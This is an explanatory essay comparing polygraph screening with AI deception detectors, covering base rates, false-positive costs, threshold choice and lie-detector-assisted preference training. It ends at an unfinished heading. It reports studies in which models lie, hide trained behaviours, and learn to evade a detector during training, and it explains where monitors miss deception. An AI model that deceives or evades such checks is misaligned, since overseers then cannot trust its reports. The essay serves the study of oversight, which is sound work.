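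Precision was 34% or 51%, depending on how one counts that last group. Neither figure can be applied to deception, because deception is harder for an analyst to confirm than a leaked password. The false positives look familiar, though. They came largely from sessions with a lot of context, such as analysis of large codebases, and many were cautious referrals of complicated but innocent work.

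## What did the polygraph debate establish about screening for deception?

The polygraph debate showed that a lie detector can work fairly well on suspects in a known crime and still be a poor way to find one spy among thousands of employees. Much of the difference comes from the base rate. Screening questions are also vaguer, and agencies rarely find out which of the people they screened lied.

### What a polygraph measures

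A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while someone answers yes/no questions. No pattern in these readings is unique to lying, so examiners compare a person's reactions to different questions. *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* gives examples from the most common format, the comparison question test. The examiner asks about the crime ("Did you rob the Mart last night?") and about something broader ("Did you ever take something that did not belong to you?"). Ideally, everyone answers "no" to the broader question and is either lying or at least unsure. In theory, innocent people then react more strongly to the broader question, and the robber reacts more strongly to the one about the robbery.

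An innocent person may find an accusation of robbery more alarming than a question about petty theft. In its 2003 report, the National Research Council points out that anxiety about the test and fear of being judged deceptive affect the readings whether or not the person is lying. It cites evidence that truthful people may react the way liars are expected to if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others believe they are guilty. AI probes have a similar weakness, since they can respond to role-play and fiction as well as to lies.

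Another format, the concealed information test, avoids much of this by testing recognition. The examiner might ask where a murder victim was found and offer six places. An innocent person who knows nothing about the case has a one-in-six chance of reacting most strongly to the right one, and a 1 in 36 chance of doing so on two such questions. In CREST's *The Polygraph*, a debate hosted by a British centre for security research, the psychologist Aldert Vrij calls this the best polygraph test available. The test needs details that only the culprit would recognise, so it rarely helps with screening, where nobody knows whether there has been a crime.

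### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The council's committee measured accuracy using 57 studies, all about specific incidents and most about mock crimes. It concluded that such tests separate lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection". It thought the studies overestimated accuracy in real investigations and that screening would be even less accurate.

To show what this meant for the government, the National Research Council imagined testing 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which was more than it expected of any polygraph in the field. The index is the same measure as AUROC. The council worked out the results for two thresholds, a "suspicious" one that catches most spies and a "friendly" one that spares most innocent people:

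| Threshold | Spies who fail | Innocent employees who fail | Precision | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% | 2 |
| Friendly | 2 | 39 | 4.9% | 8 |

The suspicious test flags about 200 innocent people for each spy it flags. If the accuracy index were 0.80, it would flag about 450, and at 0.70 about 630. So we don't have to settle how accurate the polygraph is to see that most people who fail a screening test will be innocent.

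In a criminal inquiry, by contrast, if half of 10,000 suspects are guilty, the test with the suspicious threshold flags about 4,000 guilty people and 800 innocent ones, so 83% of its flags are right. With the friendly threshold, 98% are right. The National Research Council warned that people who think the polygraph works well enough for criminal cases should not assume that this justifies using it for screening.

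The council's example was generous to the polygraph, but it is about right for one of the better AI probes on trained lies. At the suspicious threshold, the example's false-positive rate is 16%, much higher than the 1% or 2% that AI researchers usually aim for, but the two can be compared at 2%. The council assumed that the scores of liars and truthful people follow two bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, an index of 0.90 gives a recall of about 40% at a 2% false-positive rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe had the same median recall at that rate on models trained to hide a behaviour.

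### Why passing a friendly test clears nobody

The friendly test classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. The chance that a given employee is a spy is 1 in 1,000 before the test and about 1 in 1,250 after a pass, so the employer has learned almost nothing. A pass on the suspicious test lowers the chance to about 1 in 4,200.

The National Research Council met people from several agencies, including the FBI, and found a widespread belief that someone who passed a polygraph test was "cleared" of suspicion. Yet the agencies seemed to be using lenient thresholds, which few people fail. In 8,784 counterintelligence tests that the Defense Department reported, only 290 people, about 3%, reacted significantly or volunteered substantive information. On the bell-curve model, a test that flags 3% of people would catch just under half of the spies at an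 accuracy index of 0.90 and about a quarter at 0.80. The council thought that Robert Hanssen, who spied from inside the FBI for 15 years, would probably have gone undetected for much of that time even if he had taken three such tests.

The FBI seems to have set a much lower threshold for judging someone deceptive in criminal cases than in screening its own employees. Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*, describe testimony by an FBI supervisor that the bureau put great weight on not missing liars, put almost none on avoiding false positives, and treated inconclusive results as signs of deception. Honts had estimated from government data that 83% of innocent people tested under this policy would be interrogated. By contrast, among 700 FBI employees tested after the Hanssen case, fewer than 1% had results that the bureau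 could not resolve. We therefore learn little from hearing that someone "failed an FBI polygraph" unless we know which threshold the examiner used.

AI deception detectors with strict limits on false positives are often "friendly" tests in the council's sense. The FIBS probe caught only 17% of the self-promotion organism's lies at its 2% false positive setting, so an honest-looking score from that model would have been weak evidence of honesty.

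### Consistency, secret software and added value

The detailed quality controls in federal polygraph programmes impressed the National Research Council, but it warned that examiners can agree with each other and still be wrong. If each examiner scores charts in their own way, averaging their scores will partly cancel out their errors. Giving them all the same precise but mistaken instructions would make them agree more often but make their average less accurate.

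Language models that grade other models can have the same problem. Judging each run three times, as in *AgentDecept*, removes some random error, but it can't remove a mistake that the grading model makes every time.

Asonov and colleagues argued that an unbiased professional could detect a polygraph examiner's errors by reviewing the session. *The unassailable nature of ground truth in scientific research* replies that a disagreement between reviewer and examiner shows only that their opinions differ, because the reviewer doesn't know the truth either. That seems right if the reviewer has only the polygraph charts. A reviewer with independent evidence, such as bank records, could show that the examiner was wrong.

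The National Research Council also had trouble checking computerised scoring. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory claimed success for its scoring software and gave the council's committee a working copy, but not enough documentation to verify the claims. When the committee asked for more, the laboratory said either that the material was proprietary or that the work was unfinished. The council expected the performance claimed for such software to fall markedly on new groups of people. Readers of OpenAI's system card have similar trouble checking its 81% precision estimate, because the dataset behind it is internal.

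Even an accurate test is worth using only if it adds to what investigators already know, a property psychologists call incremental validity. The council found no study that measured this for the polygraph. Security officials said that polygraph tests turned up more disqualifying information than background checks did, but the council couldn't tell whether the tests were detecting lies or just frightening people into talking. It knew of no evidence that people confess more readily during a real polygraph test than when they are attached to an inert machine they believe is a polygraph.

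AI researchers can measure a detector's added value much more easily than polygraph researchers can, but they have found little so far. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe did no better overall at detecting trained lies than asking the model whether it had been truthful, and adding signals from inside the model improved EleutherAI's text monitor only slightly.

### What agencies and courts did about it

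The CIA had already, at one point, accumulated several hundred polygraph cases that it could not resolve, and the officers involved were in effect suspended, some of them for years. The Webster Commission, which reviewed the FBI's security programmes in 2002, described a "devastating effect on morale". It still wanted the FBI to use polygraphs more widely, but advised against punishing anybody solely because of a result.

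The commission also wanted to limit testing to the people who could do the most damage, and claimed this would minimise the risk of false positives. The National Research Council disagreed. Testing fewer people produces fewer false accusations in total, but each flag is just as likely to be wrong unless the smaller group contains a larger share of spies. People with access to the most valuable secrets can do more harm, but they aren't necessarily more likely to spy.

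The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, changed its polygraph policy slowly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the department began screening about 800 people in 1999, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen weapons secrets. Congress then expanded the programme. When the council's report came out, the energy secretary at first proposed to keep screening, with a plan that could have covered more than 20,000 people. After senators criticised the plan, the department issued a rule in 2006 that required a specific cause for each test, and it expected to test 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2006–2007. Some screening continued because the rule counted random selection as a cause.

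The Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006) also require people in certain high-risk jobs to undergo a wider evaluation every five years. That evaluation may include a polygraph test, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Covered persons subject to a CI evaluation and polygraph* as it stood in July 2026.

The department's limits on the use of polygraph results were also still in force as of June 2026. *Limits on use of polygraph examination results*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, bars the department and its contractors from taking adverse action against someone solely because of a "significant response" or "no opinion" result. They also can't substitute such a result for any other required investigation. An earlier version said "deception indicated" instead of "significant response". The new wording is better because it reports what the machine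 recorded and leaves open why the person reacted.

An official could still satisfy the word "solely", though, by combining a failed test with some trivial piece of evidence. The National Research Council found no written standard, at the Energy Department or elsewhere, for how much weight a polygraph result should get. When it asked for the department's manual on the subject, officials first said the manual was for internal use only and later that it wasn't finished. The council understood that follow-up investigations at the department almost always cleared the person, except when the person had admitted something during the test.

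Courts have been more sceptical than security agencies. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a military rule that excludes all polygraph evidence, because scientists disagreed substantially about whether the test was valid. The ruling left other jurisdictions free to admit such evidence. Honts and colleagues report that about half of US states admit polygraph results if both sides agree, and that New Mexico has admitted them without such an agreement since 1975. New Mexico requires the side presenting a result to hand over the data, a recording and details of every polygraph test the person has taken. Otherwise, someone could keep taking tests and show the court only the one they passed.

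The US government still uses polygraphs to look for leakers. In 2026, some of the highest-ranking US military officials had to take tests in a leak investigation, according to CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*. In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, O'Neill (2026) draws on 27 years at the CIA to warn about the certainty such tests seem to convey. Examiners in a leak investigation can ask about a specific event, as they can in a criminal inquiry, but the base rate may be much lower. Suppose 50 people had access to a document and one leaked it. At an index of 0.90 and the suspicious threshold, about eight innocent people would fail, and the leaker would have a one-in-five chance of passing.

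### The defenders' case

Defenders of screening say that it deters wrongdoing and gets people to admit things, whatever its accuracy. The National Research Council thought this was probably true to some extent, but noted that the benefit depends on people believing that the polygraph works. It also found little research on deterrence.

The evidence that polygraph testing prompts admissions is stronger. In the CREST debate, the forensic psychiatrist Don Grubin describes a British study of sex offenders under supervision, in which areas that used the polygraph got about five times as many new disclosures relevant to managing the offenders. After a further trial, Britain made testing mandatory for some sex offenders and rolled it out nationally in 2014. Vrij accepts that testing produces more disclosures but says it has no effect on reoffending, which he considers more important. The polygraph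 also comes after the other interviews, so anything new an offender says is credited to it. Someone who fails may also admit to something minor to satisfy the examiner.

Honts and colleagues combined 138 datasets on the comparison question test and found a correlation of 0.69 between the truth and the test result, which they convert to an AUROC of 0.91. They also point out that people judging lies unaided are right only about 54% of the time, so giving up the polygraph could leave police with something worse. Two of the three authors disclose that they are licensed polygraph examiners.

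Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, had reached a much less favourable conclusion. They accept that the test performs better than chance, but say that its error rate is unknown and that the quality of the research has hardly improved since the council's report.

Much of the dispute is about how field studies establish guilt, usually by confession. Suppose a test is no better than a coin toss. Police give it to 100 guilty suspects, 50 fail, and 20 of those confess under interrogation. Nobody interrogates the 50 who passed, so their guilt is never confirmed. A study of the confirmed cases would include only the 20 who confessed, all of whom failed, so the test would appear to catch every liar. AI developers could make the same mistake by having people review only flagged transcripts and then calculating recall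 from the deceptions those reviewers confirm.

Honts and colleagues answer that the correlation was also fairly high, at 0.64, in experiments, where researchers know who is lying. Two field studies that didn't rely on confessions in the usual way found correlations of 0.72 and 0.80. *Fallacies in the estimation of the validity of the Comparison Question Polygraph* (Ben-Shakhar and Iacono, 2021) is the most recent critique of the method behind the 0.80 figure. The experiments make it hard to believe that the test works no better than chance. But they can't show its error rate among real suspects, so the critics are right that this rate remains unknown.

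The outcome of this dispute matters less for screening than its intensity suggests, because the defenders' estimate of 0.91 is almost exactly the accuracy index that the council used when it calculated 200 false accusations per spy. Honts and colleagues also left broad pre-employment screening tests out of their analysis, so 0.91 isn't an estimate of accuracy for that use.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

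The distinction between asking about a specific incident and screening also applies well to AI. "Did all the tests pass?" is about one event, and the answer can be checked against a log. "Do you have a hidden objective?" is more like the screening question "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" The National Research Council observed that neither the employee nor the examiner may know what counts as a truthful answer to that question, since employees would differ on whether to include telling a spouse about their work. The model that admitted to a "hidden" objective but denied having a "secret" one may have faced a similar ambiguity.

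Testers have advantages with a model that no polygraph examiner has with a person. They can copy the model, ask it the same question a thousand times, and change one detail of the situation while keeping the rest the same. People who take repeated polygraph tests learn how the test works, Vrij warns, but a fresh copy of a model remembers nothing from the last session. Testers can also run the detector on thousands of the model's honest replies to measure how often it wrongly flags them.

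Detectors that read a model's activations may also have more room for improvement than the polygraph. The National Research Council expected only modest gains from further work on the polygraph, because the bodily responses it measures are ambiguous. Activations may not have this problem, since a probe trained on one kind of lie can often detect that kind almost perfectly, even if it fails on others.

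Training can also defeat a detector. People can learn to beat a polygraph to some extent, and the council found that conscious effort can alter every signal a polygraph measures. But each person has to learn this separately, while every copy of a model has what the model learned in training. If developers penalise a model each time a detector flags it, the model may learn to stop lying or to lie in ways that the detector misses. It can learn to evade the detector without anyone intending it, as with the model that summarised loan applications.

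AI agents leave detailed records of what they did, so checking a model's claim about an action is often simpler than finding out whether an employee once copied a file. A model's claims about its goals can be harder to check than a person's. A spy knows that they are a spy, even if no investigator can prove it, but the Bird Labs model may have believed its own denials when it talked to free users.

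## What does a false accusation against a model cost?

The cost of a false flag depends on what people do next. A reviewer who reads the transcript and clears the model loses some time, and no accusation follows. A developer who believes the flag may retrain or hold back a sound model. The costs fall on different people, and each group also has something to lose when a detector misses a real deception:

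| Who pays | Cost of a false flag or accusation | Cost of a missed deception | Evidence on false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Time, and attention for the next case | A harder investigation later | Studies of similar review work |
| Users | Blocked or delayed work | Acting on a false report | One company's data on blocked actions |
| Developers | Extra labelling, delay, retraining a sound model | Releasing a deceptive model, or training it to deceive more | Training experiments; reasoning about delay |
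| The public | Warnings that people may learn to ignore | Harm that comes without warning | Conflicting studies of tornado warnings |

### Reviewers' time and attention

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) includes a worked example from customer service in which a false alarm costs $0.42, for 30 seconds of a senior agent's time, and a missed error costs $50. Both figures are assumptions, and they are for errors rather than lies. The invented detector raised 9,990 false flags in a million responses. Reading them at $0.42 each would cost about $4,200, or just over $5 for each of the 800 deceptions it caught.

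Deception usually takes longer to judge than a bad draft, because the reviewer has to work out what information the model had. At half an hour per case and the same wage, reviewing the false flags would cost about $250,000, or $312 per deception caught. That is far too much to pay per case for catching a chatbot that invented a book reference, but cheap for catching an agent that concealed switching off a security control.

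False accusations also take up reviewers' attention, which is harder to measure. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each risky command, and users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were shown one clearly dangerous command per session. They refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

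Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check, and the testers weren't risking their own code. The requests also concern dangerous actions, not deception. But one would expect this decline when nearly every alarm is harmless. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* cites similar results from workplaces, where frequent false alarms can make operators slower and less likely to respond.

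False flags can cause missed deceptions by tiring reviewers. If reviewers then recognise only half of the true flags from a detector with 80% recall, they catch 40% of the deceptions.

Having another language model do the review saves human attention, but that model raises false alarms too. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), giving AI overseers a detailed record of another model's work process cut missed errors from 1.4% to zero but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. Half of the work was flawed, so providing the record was worthwhile only if a missed error was at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If 1 item in 1,000 were flawed and the rates stayed the same, a missed error would have to be about 15,000 times as harmful.

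### Users whose work stops

The automatic check in Claude Code blocks actions it classifies as risky. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions, and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. After a false block, the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to continue, so the result is usually one retry. The check stops the agent and asks the user to step in only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

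If every block ended the session instead, a 200-action session with an honest model would have about a 55% chance of ending early, assuming the classifier's errors are independent. The false-positive rate would be the same, but the classifier's mistakes would harm users far more.

A false accusation of lying is probably harder to recover from than a blocked command. An agent can replace a blocked command with a safer one, but an agent that has truthfully reported passing tests has no better report to offer. If it has to answer again, it may withdraw a correct statement or add so many caveats that the statement becomes unclear. Missed deceptions also do harm, since a user who receives a false report may release untested software. One missed deception can easily harm a user more than many retries do, though probably not more than many abandoned sessions.

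### Developers who delay or retrain

A developer who wrongly concludes that a model is deceptive may postpone its release and spend weeks searching for a hidden goal that doesn't exist. Meanwhile, customers keep using the older model, which may be less honest. If the developer wrongly clears a deceptive model, it goes out to every customer. This second mistake seems worse in most cases, but the comparison is based only on reasoning, not on data.

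The evidence about detectors used in training is better. Developers often train models on human preferences. A labeller compares two responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind that labellers choose. A labeller who believes a plausible lie therefore rewards lying. Experts could catch more lies, but paying them to check every response would cost too much.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a compromise called SOLiD, short for Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors:

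1. Experts label a small set of responses as truthful or deceptive, and the developer trains a probe on the model's activations.
2. The probe scores the remaining responses. Flagged ones go to an expert, and a cheaper labeller judges the others.
3. The developer trains the model on the resulting preferences, usually with the help of a reward model, which learns to predict what the labellers prefer.

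Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples, to test this. Each example gives an AI assistant some background facts, at least one of them sensitive, and pairs a truthful answer with a deceptive one. In one example, a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened with an app's recommendations. The assistant admits in the truthful answer that a fault showed unsuitable content to children, and says in the deceptive one that everything has been normal.

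They simulated the labellers with a scoring rule. An undetected lie earned 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a flagged lie −1. The chance that a labeller prefers a response worth *a* points to one worth *b* is

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

so an undetected lie beat the truth 73% of the time, and a flagged lie did so 12% of the time. Lying still paid, provided that the probe missed it.

### When training produced honest models

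The result depended heavily on the probe's recall. Cundy and Gleave mostly used GRPO, a method in which the model generates several answers and learns from their scores. Before this training, the model lied in about 22% of its responses. Afterward, it lied in 8% if the probe's recall was 95%, but in 93% if the recall was 57%, and in that case the probe used in training missed nearly all of the lies.

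The training method also affected how often models lied. Models trained with DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of answers instead of answers the model generates during training, lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of detector recall. Penalizing models for drifting away from an honest reference model also reduced lying if the penalty was strong enough. At a recall of around 70%, models lied about 90% of the time when the penalty was weak, and strengthening it brought that rate down towards zero.

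The simulated labellers preferred undetected lies by design, so the 93% figure isn't an estimate of how often ordinary training would go wrong. But the experiment shows why developers can't simply minimise false flags. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe caught about 91% of lies, in the range where GRPO produced mostly honest models. At 0.1%, it caught about 68%, just inside the range where GRPO produced mostly deceptive models. The lower false-positive rate would give a reviewer much better precision, but using it in training could produce a much less honest model.

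### What a false flag costs in SOLiD

In SOLiD, a false flag costs mainly money, because an expert reads the flagged response, recognises it as honest, and lets it keep its 1 point. Cundy and Gleave give an example with 120,000 responses, half of them lies, and a probe with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Experts review 48,600 flagged responses, only 600 of which are honest.

If only 1 response in 1,000 were a lie, about 1,200 of roughly 1,300 flags would be false. Experts checking the flags would still read only about 1% of the responses. Training the probe would take more expert work. Cundy and Gleave's example uses 3,000 lies, and finding them by checking random responses would take about 3 million expert labels. They got a usable but less accurate probe from 300 labelled examples, but finding even 300 lies this way would take about 300,000 labels.

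A developer would probably have to train the detector on lies from another dataset, and that can raise the false-positive rate sharply. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a separate study from the one on FIBS. They did the work at FAR.AI, the research organisation where Cundy and Gleave also work. With the threshold set to catch 90% of lies, a probe trained on DolusChat itself flagged 0.3% of honest responses from Llama models and 1.9% from Qwen models. Probes trained on other datasets flagged 3.7% to 14% of honest Llama responses. Probes trained on the MASK honesty benchmark flagged 43% to 67% of honest Qwen responses.

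At a false positive rate of 43%, experts would have to read more than 50,000 of the 120,000 responses if nearly all of them were honest, so SOLiD would save little work. Training a probe on text written by other models can also produce many false positives. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a probe on other models' answers and applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model's own answers. At high recall, the probe flagged more than half of the truthful ones.

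Their main result is more encouraging. At 99% recall, the share of responses that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. The trend held when recall was at least 80%, although they ran few experiments on the largest model.

### When the false flag becomes a lesson

SOLiD-Defer is a cheaper variant with no expert review. Every flagged response gets −1 point, which saves all 48,600 expert labels in the example with 120,000 responses. An honest response that the probe wrongly flags also gets −1, so the model is trained on the false accusation.

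The scoring rule gives the size of the effect. This table shows how often a labeller would prefer a wrongly flagged honest response to each alternative:

| Alternative | SOLiD | SOLiD-Defer |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected lie | 27% | 5% |
| Flagged lie | 88% | 50% |
| Unflagged honest response | 50% | 12% |

The experiments contained no pairs like those in the last row, because every comparison set a truthful answer against a deceptive one. In ordinary training data, where lies are rarer, most pairs would be two honest answers. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, SOLiD-Defer would punish more than twelve honest responses for every lie it caught.

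The evidence on how much harm false positives do is mixed. In early tests by Cundy and Gleave, lying became more common again when recall rose above 90% and false positives became substantial. They suggest that the false positives may have given the model extra information about the detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran more experiments and found that SOLiD-Defer did about as well as SOLiD, even with a borrowed probe that flagged up to about half of the honest responses. Yet they warn in their summary for developers that the two methods perform similarly only while false positives are low.

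The larger study is better evidence about how often the trained models deceive, but it did not examine how the training affected their other abilities, where false flags could do unnoticed damage. For example, if a probe tends to flag honest reports of bad news, SOLiD-Defer might teach the model to avoid giving bad news without increasing its measured rate of deception.

### Will the public stop heeding warnings?

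If developers or auditors repeatedly accuse models of deception and turn out to be wrong, people may ignore a later accusation that is true. The closest evidence comes from tornado warnings, and it is conflicting.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared tornado casualties across parts of the United States that had different false-alarm rates. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, the study found strong evidence that more false alarms locally meant more deaths and injuries. The article also reports that almost 80% of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false around the time of the deadly 2011 season. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, 92.6% of the invented deception detector's flags would be false, a higher share than in Birmingham.

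However, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that a county's actual false-alarm rate didn't predict whether residents of the southeastern United States took shelter. Residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their estimates of the false-alarm rate didn't correlate with the actual rate. Casualties are a more direct measure of harm than a survey, but places with many false alarms may also differ in other ways.

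People who don't know how often tornado warnings are wrong probably don't know how often deception detectors are wrong either. One widely reported retraction of an accusation could therefore damage trust more than a high error rate that nobody publicises. A missed deception could also damage trust if people learn that the developers had a detector that failed to catch it.

### Does a detector make people accuse more?

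A false accusation harms a model's reputation only if somebody believes it. The best experiments on whether people believe accusations concern accusations against humans. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) had 2,040 people each judge one written statement about somebody's weekend plans. The participants knew that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus.

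Without help, 19% of the judges made an accusation. In a second group, where everyone saw the verdict of a lie-detection program, 30% did. A third group could buy the verdict for 5 pence, and about a third of them did. Of those buyers, 58% made an accusation. When the verdict was "lie", 85% of the buyers made an accusation, compared with 40% of the judges in the second group.

Buying the verdict may not have made people more obedient. Von Schenk and colleagues point out that the results fit a simpler story, in which about 30% of people want the program's verdict and follow it while the rest ignore it. The reported percentages translate into these numbers of accusations, with 510 judges in each group:

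| Program's verdict | Correct accusations | False accusations |
|---|---|---|
| Not available | 40 | 58 |
| Shown to everybody | 94 | 61 |
| Available to buy | 83 | 79 |

Showing everybody the verdict more than doubled the number of correct accusations and hardly changed the number of false ones. But half the statements were lies, and the program wrongly flagged 47% of the truthful ones. If everybody told the truth and the people who bought the verdict behaved the same way, they would accuse about 43% of honest people.

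*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025; published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026) found more resistance to AI accusations. The study showed 373 people a fictitious AI's verdicts on statements about events such as car accidents and surgery. The more confidently the AI called a statement a lie, the further people moved their own rating towards truthful. When the AI was highly accurate, its AUROC fell from 0.90 alone to 0.76 after people adjusted its ratings.

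The scale may explain part of this resistance, because someone who ignored the AI and always answered near the middle would differ most from its most confident verdicts. But that doesn't account for the loss of accuracy. The participants also had no money at stake, and nothing happened to the people they accused.

The two studies are compatible if people who want a machine's verdict tend to follow it and others tend to resist it. An auditor who has chosen to use a deception detector may then be more inclined to believe its flags than a customer who is shown a flag without asking for it. People might also accuse a chatbot of lying more readily than they would a person, because doing so carries less social risk. Neither experiment tested accusations against AI models, so both of these ideas are guesses.

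## Where should the threshold be set?

The right threshold depends on how common deception is, how much harm each kind of error does, and what someone plans to do about a flag. A score high enough to justify a second look at a transcript may be far too low to justify a public accusation. Signal detection theory gives a way to calculate how strong the evidence has to be in each case.

### Two overlapping distributions

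*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the theory with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure in the eye. In its example, pressure ranges from 0 to 40 units in normal eyes and from 10 to 50 in diseased ones, so a reading of 25 could come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 or above will miss some diseased eyes and wrongly diagnose some healthy ones. Lowering the cut-off to 20 would catch more of the disease but also produce more wrong diagnoses in healthy eyes.

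Detector scores for honest and deceptive responses overlap in the same way, so moving the threshold to reduce false accusations means missing more deception, and vice versa. A better detector separates the two sets of scores further, which can reduce both kinds of error.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. A very strict threshold is near the bottom left, where the detector flags almost nothing, and a very lenient one is near the top right, where it flags almost everything. AUROC, the area under this curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a developer still has to pick one.

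The slope of the curve helps with that choice. Suppose a developer lowers the threshold slightly, and the detector now flags another 2% of deceptive responses and another 0.1% of honest ones. The slope at that point is 20, which means that scores just below the old threshold are 20 times as common among deceptive responses as among honest ones. This slope is the likelihood ratio of a single score. The ratio r ÷ f used earlier is usually higher because it averages over every response above the threshold, including the most suspicious. The threshold should depend on the weakest flags, because a small change adds or removes only those.

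### When is acting cheaper than not acting?

Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, each measured against making the right decision. If p is the probability that a response is deceptive, acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

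If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, it makes sense to act whenever the probability of deception is above 1%. If the two errors are equally harmful, the probability has to be above 50%.

Using this rule directly requires scores that behave like probabilities. In *WOLF* (2025), a study of language models playing the hidden-role game Werewolf, this means that about 60% of statements with a suspicion score of 0.6 should be deceptive. But a detector that meets this standard on a test set may not meet it elsewhere. Suppose half of the responses in a test set are deceptive, and 90% of the responses that a probe scores at 0.9 are deceptive. The likelihood ratio for that score is then 9. In traffic where 1 response in 1,000 is deceptive, the same score means odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of 0.9%.

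It is often easier to put the base rate into the rule itself. Because a score multiplies the odds of deception by its likelihood ratio, acting is cheaper when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − b) ÷ b) × (C_FP ÷ C_FN)

where b is the base rate. Swets and colleagues trace this formula to a 1954 paper on detecting electronic signals. Their version lists the benefits of correct decisions separately, but it gives the same threshold, because only the difference between the right and the wrong decision matters.

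At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the odds against deception are 999 to 1. If a false alarm and a miss are equally harmful, a score justifies a flag only if it is at least 999 times as likely under deception as under honesty. If a false alarm is nine times as harmful as a miss, the score has to be at least 8,991 times as likely. If a miss is 999 times as harmful as a false alarm, any evidence that favours deception is enough.

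The next table applies the rule to a million responses, 1,000 of them deceptive. It assumes a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 whose scores for honest and deceptive responses follow two bell curves of equal width. The National Research Council used the same model in its example of ten spies.

| Relative cost of errors | Act if the probability of deception is above | Likelihood ratio needed | True flags | False flags |
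|---|---|---|---|---|
| A miss costs 999 times a false alarm | 0.1% | 1 | 818 | about 182,000 |
| A miss costs 100 times a false alarm | 1% | 10 | 358 | about 14,800 |
| Equal costs | 50% | 999 | about 2 | about 1 |
| A false alarm costs 9 times a miss | 90% | 8,991 | almost none | almost none |

If a false accusation is as bad as a missed deception, it is best to ignore nearly everything this detector flags at ordinary thresholds. *Detecting Infrequent Deception*, a paper on the polygraph and similar devices, similarly concludes from its own equations that detecting rare deception requires far higher accuracy than even the most enthusiastic supporters of those devices claim.

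The bell curves probably overstate how well the detector works at strict thresholds. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that look inside a model for signs of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass its safety training. For several kinds of attack, the detectors caught far fewer jailbreaks than two bell curves with the same AUROC would predict.

### A different threshold for each response

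The threshold given by the formula depends on the response to an alarm. A false alarm does the least harm when it leads only to a second look, more when it pauses an agent, and the most when it leads to a public accusation. If a missed deception is equally harmful in all three cases, the probability of deception needed to justify the response rises from the first to the third, so each response needs its own threshold.

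Swets and colleagues describe how law schools apply two thresholds to one score, which combines an applicant's grades and test results. By default, the school admits applicants above one cut-off and rejects those below another, and the admissions committee reads the files in between more closely. A developer could similarly send moderately suspicious transcripts to a reviewer and pause an agent only at a much higher score.

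Cooney and colleagues make a related distinction between two hopes for lie detectors. The weaker hope is that a detector will be one useful auditing tool among many, even if it really detects general misbehaviour rather than lying specifically. The stronger hope is that it will support confident claims about what a model believes. A threshold good enough for the first use shouldn't be applied to the second without new evidence.

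Something like this happened with HIV blood tests. Manufacturers chose the thresholds when laboratories were screening donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood. According to Swets and colleagues, the thresholds stayed the same when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people, and across populations with very different infection rates. Estimated rates ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk donors to 45,000 per 100,000 at methadone clinics. Even if the harm from each kind of error stayed the same, that range would move the required likelihood ratio from about 3,000 to about 1.

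In the table's last row, the detector almost never produces a score strong enough to support a public charge. The charge would have to rest mainly on other evidence, which investigators can gather after the detector raises a flag.

### Three ways to choose

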